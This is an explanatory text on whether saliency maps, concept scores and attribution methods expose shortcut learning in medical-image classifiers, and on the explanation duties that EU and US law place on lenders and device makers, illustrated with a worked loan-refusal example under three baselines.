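Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In some training sets they planted a shortcut in one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

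They checked that each network had learned its shortcut by adding the tag, stripes or blur to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

$$\mathrm{SC}_j=\Pr\big[\text{prediction}=j\text{ after adding the feature}\;\big|\;\text{prediction}\ne j\text{ before}\big]$$

Here $j$ is the class with the planted shortcut. A network counted as reliant if this score was above 0.85, and as clean if the score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

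The researchers then compared saliency maps from the two kinds of network using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomisation tests. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the scores for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
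| Reliant network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant against clean network on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when the image contained it and the network used it. The second row shows false alarms: maps of the clean network also marked the tag, though somewhat less. The plain gradient did even worse on the dog photographs, where its maps resembled the tag more closely for the clean network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag on such a map could not have told which network had produced it.

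The third row represents an auditor who has no tagged images. With guided backpropagation, the reliant network's maps looked largely the same as a clean network's, so they wouldn't alert an auditor to the shortcut. With the other three methods, the similarity was weak. But an auditor has only one network and wouldn't know what a clean network's maps should look like, and the maps of two clean networks might also differ this much. The researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut, which is plausible, but these scores are weak support for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same problem and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

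The blurred background was harder to find. None of the four methods reliably indicated it, even on images that contained the blur.

TCAV scores revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested them as concepts. In a separate test, the researchers used only concepts that a radiologist would use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for reliant and clean networks did not differ significantly, but with only a few concepts tested, this is weak evidence that the scores were the same. TCAV raised no false alarms on the clean networks, but it did in the ICON skin-cancer experiment, where the lens was correlated with melanoma in the audit set itself.

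The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by how much each one influenced the network's error on a given test image. When the test image had a tag, tagged training images rose in the ranking for the network that relied on the tag. To detect this reliance, the auditor therefore needed a tagged test image and a reason to notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

### What people did with the explanations

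Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations of the dog-breed networks to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean network, not told | Clean network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
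|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the network that relied on a shortcut. The TCAV results would have listed the shortcut by name, whereas people shown a SmoothGrad map had to recognise it themselves.

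The explanations still made people who had not been told more doubtful about the reliant network, though not doubtful enough to reject it. Their median rating of that network was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, and the researchers report these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the same group rated the clean network at 4. These participants were judging pictures of dogs, so it is unclear whether experienced medical auditors would do better.

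### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Developers often show doctors saliency maps as evidence that a classifier relies on the right part of an image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well these maps locate ten findings, including fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group outlined it again to show how closely radiologists agree. The researchers tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, with up to three network designs, and averaged across 30 trained networks for each combination.

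One measure was *intersection over union*, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The other measure was the *hit rate*, the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lay inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can give conflicting results. In one example, a map of fluid around the lungs had an IoU of only 0.078 but counted as a hit.

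Grad-CAM generally did best, so the researchers compared it with the second group of radiologists. Its average IoU was 24% lower than theirs in the journal version of the paper (26.6% in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29% lower. Its IoU was significantly worse for five of the ten findings and significantly better for two, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76% lower.

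Medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers show that a poor map doesn't imply a poor classifier. The networks detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, but the maps' IoU was only 0.163 and their hit rate 0.357. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to trace a thin tube, which may account for much of the poor localization. The networks might also have used other signs that a patient had a device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method caused a poor result. Even a perfect overlap score would show only that the maps were plausible.

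The results may also overstate how good the maps that a doctor would see are. The comparison included only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, and maps from single networks were worse than maps averaged over 30 networks. Maps were generally worse when the network was less confident, so they would tend to help a doctor least in doubtful cases.

Some newer results look much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images, with a hit rate of 0.91. The few lesions that the maps missed were typically very small or faint, which matches the earlier pattern. Three radiologists' accuracy also rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with the maps, but they had already read the same scans without them, so some of the gain could come from seeing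 the scans twice.

Reviews of this kind can miss errors because of the images they include. In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review left out any case in which a shortcut had led to a wrong answer. Even so, the clinicians noted that 9 maps focused on visible artefacts. The developers could test whether the network relied on these artefacts by removing them and running it again.

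### Naming the shortcut

The COVID-19 researchers knew that markers were a possible shortcut, and in the blind test the explanations worked best when people knew what to look for. A suspected shortcut that is hard to see can become easy to test for once someone names it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests collections of COVID-19 X-rays with classifiers that each detect one named feature. If such a detector can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness is similar to the blur that every saliency method performed poorly on. However, this finding is about the data, and a classifier trained on COVIDx might still ignore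 sharpness.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut could use Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which draws saliency maps for many images and groups them into clusters. The auditor then looks for odd patterns in a few clusters instead of in thousands of maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy in conditions common in medicine, with little data and a shortcut that nearly always accompanies one class. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between shortcut and class.

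### Labelling the examples

Those rare images also matter for repairing a classifier. Four of the five repair methods in the study need at least some of the images to be labelled by group, such as "benign with ruler". The researchers ran these methods once with correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They conclude that needing labels limits the practical use of many repair methods, because labelling by hand is often infeasible and SpRAy isn't reliable enough to replace it.

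It is also hard to check a repair when few images break the link between rulers and melanoma. Suppose a developer sets aside 100 skin photographs for validation, half of them melanomas. If rulers appear in 98% of the melanomas and 2% of the benign moles, the set contains only one melanoma without a ruler and one benign mole with one. Accuracy on each of these groups can only be 0% or 100%, so the developer can't tell which version of the classifier relies less on rulers.

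Repair methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the only method tested that doesn't need group labels, was the most consistent. It alters images slightly until the classifier's prediction changes, then adds these images to the training data to break the link between shortcut and class. One of the study's two authors also led the work that introduced CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. The result is evidence that explanations can help a developer repair a classifier, which is a different task from discovering a shortcut in an outside audit.

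Another way to save labour would be to let a general-purpose model label the concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on 40 photographs of the retina: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answers written questions about a picture. Each model labelled lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye. The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of them and recorded how each concept's score changed. They did not test a diagnostic classifier.

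If a score reflects the right evidence, it should change more when the masks hide more of that evidence. For Qwen's blood vessel scores, the correlation between the change in score and the amount of evidence hidden ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across four datasets and was significant in all of them. For its lesion scores, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 and was never significant. MedSAM's lesion scores had higher correlations, from 0.41 to 0.62, but these were significant in only two datasets. Neither model was reliable enough for an auditor to use for all three concepts.

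Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital-service logo to the photographs. The date barely changed Qwen's explanations for lesions, which had an overlap of 0.98 to 1.00 with the originals. This stability is no reason to trust the explanations, because they had little demonstrable connection to the lesions. The logo changed MedSAM's explanations for blood vessels a great deal, with an overlap of 0.25 to 0.43. The exact figures are uncertain because there were ten photographs per dataset and the regions were far larger than many lesions. The results are still a good reason to check a sample of automatic labels by hand before building a concept vector from them.

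### Testing the lead

Even with a suspected feature and labelled examples, an auditor gets only an indication that the network uses the feature. The COVID-19 audit went further by swapping the markers. The blind test's design shows how much an auditor can learn from such a change. Some maps of the clean networks highlighted the tag strongly enough to suggest a shortcut, but adding the tag to an image changed a clean network's prediction to any given class less than 10% of the time. An auditor who ran that test would have dismissed the false alarm. The same kind of test would have exposed reliance on the blurred background, which neither the maps nor TCAV revealed. Blurring the backgrounds of ordinary images would have changed the reliant network's prediction to the planted class in more than 85% of cases, and the auditor would have needed only the predictions to see it.

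## What the law requires in regulated decisions

Editing the inputs is often enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. A lender or a device manufacturer may have to do more, because the law can require it to explain the system to a customer, a user or a regulator. The main provisions in the European Union and the United States specify who must be able to understand what, but they mostly leave the method open and don't mention saliency maps or concept probes.

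| Rule | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | A system it can interpret, with instructions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, through the design | People who oversee the system | The means to understand, question and override it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
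| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Controller of the personal data | Person the data describe | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditor | Refused applicant | Specific reasons for the refusal |

### Roles and dates under the AI Act

The AI Act places these duties on *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring. Annex I lists laws on regulated products, including medical devices. A lending model therefore falls under Annex III, and a melanoma classifier normally falls under Annex I.

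Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the Act's definitions of the two main roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, and one that builds a model for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

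The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed, so it probably has no practical effect before December 2027 either. This is an inference from the Act's structure that no court has confirmed.

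The amendment also leaves it unclear which duties will apply to makers of medical devices. A new paragraph allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law listed in Section A of Annex I already gives equal or better protection. The original Act listed medical-device law in that section. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects.

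### What a provider owes a deployer

The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret and properly use its output. The provider must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These must describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

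Such a system could include a saliency map, but the text doesn't require every system to have one, and a map would not be enough if deployers couldn't interpret it. A hospital that receives a heat map of a mole would need to know which output the map explains, what baseline it uses and whether a bright region means that removing the feature would change the diagnosis. Without that information, the map may make the output harder to interpret correctly.

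Other items on the list fit the results of altered-input tests better. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. On a plain reading, a manufacturer who knew that surgical ink caused false melanoma calls would have to disclose it. The instructions must also, when appropriate, give specifications for the input data and the system's performance for particular groups of people. Under these items, a manufacturer could tell clinics to photograph moles before marking them, and could report results separately by skin tone. A heat map contains none of these figures. A concept score could prompt the manufacturer to measure the effect of ink, but would not itself measure it.

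### What human oversight adds

Article 14 concerns the people who supervise a system while it is in use. According to DLA Piper's summary, the design must enable them to understand the system's capabilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its outputs and override or stop it where necessary. Under the original wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, they must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This is the closest the Act comes to mentioning saliency maps, although it doesn't require any particular tool.

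The same article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A map could worsen this bias, because a doctor who sees a bright region over the lesion may trust a diagnosis that depended on the ruler. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. They also think a duty to make people aware of something is difficult to enforce.

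A provider that relies on saliency maps for oversight therefore needs evidence of how they affect the people who use them. It could give doctors cases that include some of the classifier's mistakes, show the maps to half of the doctors, and compare how often each group overrides a wrong diagnosis. DLA Piper advises companies to record overrides and analyse patterns of disagreement, which would provide similar evidence once the system is in use. The Act doesn't prescribe this experiment, but a provider would struggle to present a map as an oversight measure if it made doctors less likely to catch errors.

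### What a refused applicant can ask for in Europe

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

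The article covers only some of the uses in Annex III. An applicant refused a loan could rely on it, but a patient whose mole was misdiagnosed generally could not if the classifier was high-risk only because it was a medical device.

An attribution method could help identify the main elements of a decision. It can't explain the system's role, which depends on the bank's procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed the score and had the authority to overrule it. A TCAV score is even less suitable for explaining an individual decision, because it summarises a whole class of cases. Even if "recent job change" raised the default logit for 90% of the people predicted to default, it might not have done so for the person asking.

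*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which goes beyond the article's explicit wording. This is an advocacy position, but under a non-binding recital in the Act, explanations should similarly give people a basis for exercising their rights.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For fully automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet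 how it had reached the result.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

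The words "actually applied" in the ruling suggest that a plausible explanation isn't enough if it misdescribes the system, which is close to requiring explanations to be faithful. The Court's example of different data leading to a different result resembles a counterfactual explanation much more than a list of attribution scores. However, the ruling did not approve or reject any explanation method.

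### What a refused applicant can ask for in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US creditor that refuses an application must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. The creditor can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

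Attribution methods fit this duty better than they fit the European duties, because they produce a ranked list of factors, which is roughly what the creditor has to provide. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a credit score, each with a different baseline. The creditor can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

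In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that creditors must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It also said that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them. A circular is an agency's reading of the law, and the agency can withdraw it, as the Bureau did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, not the circular.

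### A refused loan under three baselines

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

$$\text{score}=3\times\text{income}+2\times\text{balance}-\text{repayments}$$

where income is in units of $10,000 a year, the account balance is in units of $1,000 and existing debt repayments are in units of $100 a month. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 24. An applicant earns $50,000, has $4,000 in the bank and repays $600 a month. Her score is 15 + 8 − 6 = 17, so the bank refuses her.

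For a linear formula like this one, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The usual version of SHAP gives the same scores if the average of its reference group equals the baseline. The table shows the result for three baselines.

| Baseline (income, balance, repayments) | Income | Balance | Repayments | Main reason for refusal |
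|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants ($70,000, $5,000, $500) | −6 | −2 | −1 | Income too low |
| Average of applicants who only just passed ($55,000, $7,500, $650) | −1.5 | −7 | +0.5 | Balance too low |
| Zero for everything | +15 | +8 | −6 | Repayments too high |

Each row is correct and uses the same bank formula, but each baseline gives a different main reason. The first two rows correspond to the two methods in the Regulation B commentary, so a creditor could apparently tell this applicant either that her income was too low or that her balance was too low. The third row gives neither reason and would be hard to justify under the commentary.

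The third reason would also be poor advice. If the applicant paid off all her debts, her score would rise only to 23, and the bank would still refuse her. Either an extra $3,500 in her account or a rise in income of about $23,300 would be enough by itself. Telling her which changes would reverse the decision is close to the Court's example in the Dun & Bradstreet case, and it needs no baseline. The bank must still choose which of the possible changes to report, and it should not suggest one that the applicant can't make.

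A real lending model is rarely this simple, and correlated features create a further choice. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of SHAP by how they treat a feature whose value the method leaves out:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X'_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $S$ is the set of features kept at the applicant's values, and $\bar S$ is the set of remaining features. The *interventional* version on the left fills in $\bar S$ from other people's records, $X'$, regardless of the applicant's values for $S$. The *conditional* version on the right fills in $\bar S$ with values that typically accompany the applicant's values for $S$.

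Suppose the bank also records each applicant's postcode, which its formula doesn't use, and that postcode and income predict each other perfectly in its data. With all applicants as the reference group, the interventional version still assigns −6 to income and 0 to postcode. The conditional version assigns −3 to each, because knowing either one gives the same information. A creditor that listed postcode as a reason would be naming a factor its model didn't use, contrary to the Regulation B commentary. The conditional result would be more useful for investigating whether income acts as a stand-in for where people live.

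A lender can also deliberately produce a misleading list of reasons. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate among real applicants while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods query the model on artificial combinations of features, such as a low income with a very large mortgage, and a model can be built to detect these inputs and behave differently on them. Even if sex or race is missing from a list of attribution scores, the lender's model may therefore still use it. Testing real applications with only that feature changed would be better evidence, although it could miss discrimination through correlated features.

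### Bank supervisors and medical regulators

A bank also answers to its supervisors for the quality of its models. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called in 2011 guidance for "effective challenge" of a bank's models by informed people who are independent enough to criticise them. Supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law and gives a refused applicant no right to an explanation. An attribution method can help a validator find a problem, but the validator also needs to test the model's results.

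The Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, which supports banking supervisors, published a paper on explainability in 2025. The paper says that limited explainability makes it hard for banks to meet existing expectations on model risk, and that explanation techniques have weaknesses, including instability. It suggests that supervisors may need to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided banks assess and manage the risks. It also considers tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. These proposals to supervisors don't change a creditor's legal duties to an applicant.

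US medical-device law exempts some decision-support software from regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a manufacturer can't avoid regulation by adding heat maps to a melanoma classifier, however good the maps are. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts issued non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles cover a device's intended use, performance, limitations and logic, and a heat map would at best address the logic.

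### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

The AI Act names no explanation methods. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods on how well they fit the Act. All ten work with any type of model, and they include SHAP, LIME, anchors and two that find counterfactuals or similar contrasts. The researchers did not assess gradient-based saliency maps or concept probes.

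A legal expert on the team first translated each article into technical properties. For Article 86, they decided that an explanation must be stable and short, and must include every factor that influenced the output and no others. They classed resistance to deliberate manipulation as partly required. The article requires only clear and meaningful explanations, so this list is the researchers' interpretation.

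They then rated every method on every property from 1 to 5, using published studies. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers changed all of them. The final score for Article 86 averages three group scores:

$$S=\frac{\text{faithfulness}+\text{robustness}+\text{simplicity}}{3}$$

Each group score is a weighted average of ratings divided by 5. A partly required property has half the weight of a required one. SHAP received 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for simplicity, for a total of 0.80. Anchors came second with 0.68. The researchers list RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build simple rules, third with 0.67, but by their formula CEM and DiCE tie with it. CEM and DiCE both search for small changes to the input that matter to the prediction.

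SHAP's lead depends on its perfect score for faithfulness. If the two ratings behind that score were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's total would fall to 0.67, just below anchors and level with the three tied methods. Lower ratings would be easy to defend, given SHAP's mediocre results on planted artefacts and the theorems on how little its scores reveal about complex models. Sovrano and colleagues found that their ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings of the methods, which are more doubtful.

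The scale also gives a score of 0.20 to a method that lacks the property entirely, because the lowest rating is 1 and ratings are divided by 5. DiCE is rated 1 for stability because its counterfactuals change from one run to the next, so a bank using it might give two identical applicants different advice. Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores are not proof of compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the ten methods with one another. A provider could use the scores to draw up a shortlist, but would still have to test the chosen method on its own model.

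### Explanation Cards

Another proposal is to keep the usual explanation methods but require the provider to state which conclusions the results support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whom a bank advises to increase her account balance by $10,000. She saves for two years and applies again. She assumes that saving more than $10,000 wouldn't hurt and that the advice still applies now that she is two years older. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false even if the original advice was a correct counterfactual.

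An *Explanation Card* adds the missing information. The provider searches for a region of inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which the counterfactual keeps its favourable result, and then describes that region on the card in plain language. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative in the sense of their earlier theorems. The region may still be too small to be useful, so the provider has to state the region's limits on the card.

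Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records. The card's advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, more savings would also work, and housing and other loans don't matter. But the advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision. The counterfactual alone would not have revealed the checking account condition, which is odd for a bank to impose, and an auditor would want to know why the model behaves that way.

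A second card, for SHAP, is meant for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age, and 53-year-old patients have scores around zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But changing the patient's age may also change the SHAP scores of other features. In another example, among similar patients, the older ones had higher SHAP scores for age, but one patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only that patient's age.

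To reveal such cases, the card covers the 50 most similar patients. The provider changes the age of each one, records how the prediction moves, and draws the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the SHAP plot. If the lines are close together, the plot is a fair guide to what the model would do for these patients. If they are far apart, the doctor should not use it for that purpose. Günther and colleagues also prove that if each SHAP score depends almost entirely on its own feature within a region, the model there is close to a sum of separate curves:

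$$\mathbb E\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]\le d^2\varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the sum of curves, $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average variance in any feature's SHAP score that the feature itself doesn't explain. With ten features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, the typical error is at most 0.1. An error of that size could be large for a predicted probability, so the condition has to hold quite strictly for the guarantee to be useful.

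Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and give deployers material for the explanations they owe under Article 86, though neither article mentions the cards. The technical standards that European standards bodies are developing will matter more in practice, because a provider who follows a standard gains a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it.

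Nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings. The cards also depend on an honest provider, since an applicant can't check the limits without access to the model. They are designed for tables of named features rather than images. A lower and an upper limit for every pixel would mean little to a patient, and the region within those limits would probably not include the same photograph both with and without a ruler.

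### A checklist for the technical file

Sarpong and Commey wrote their ten-item reporting checklist for researchers and reviewers, but most of it would suit the technical documentation behind a lending decision. The checklist is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. The first items identify the model, the exact output, the features and the baseline. The next cover how the method treats missing features, its sampling or path, the mathematical properties it satisfies and its approximation error. The last three require a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and a list of known failures that may apply.

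One example is a SHAP explanation of a credit model with 14 features. The baseline entry specifies 1,000 records drawn from the training data, so a reader can tell that the scores compare the applicant with borrowers in general rather than with people who only just passed. In the worked case, the choice between these two baselines changed the main reason for refusal. The last entry lists a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, with a warning that the scores understate the joint effect of these two features.

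An auditor or a court could use a completed checklist to reproduce the scores and check whether the reason in the refused applicant's letter depended on a choice that the bank could as easily have made differently. The applicant herself would have little use for it, because it doesn't explain why the bank refused her or what would change its decision.
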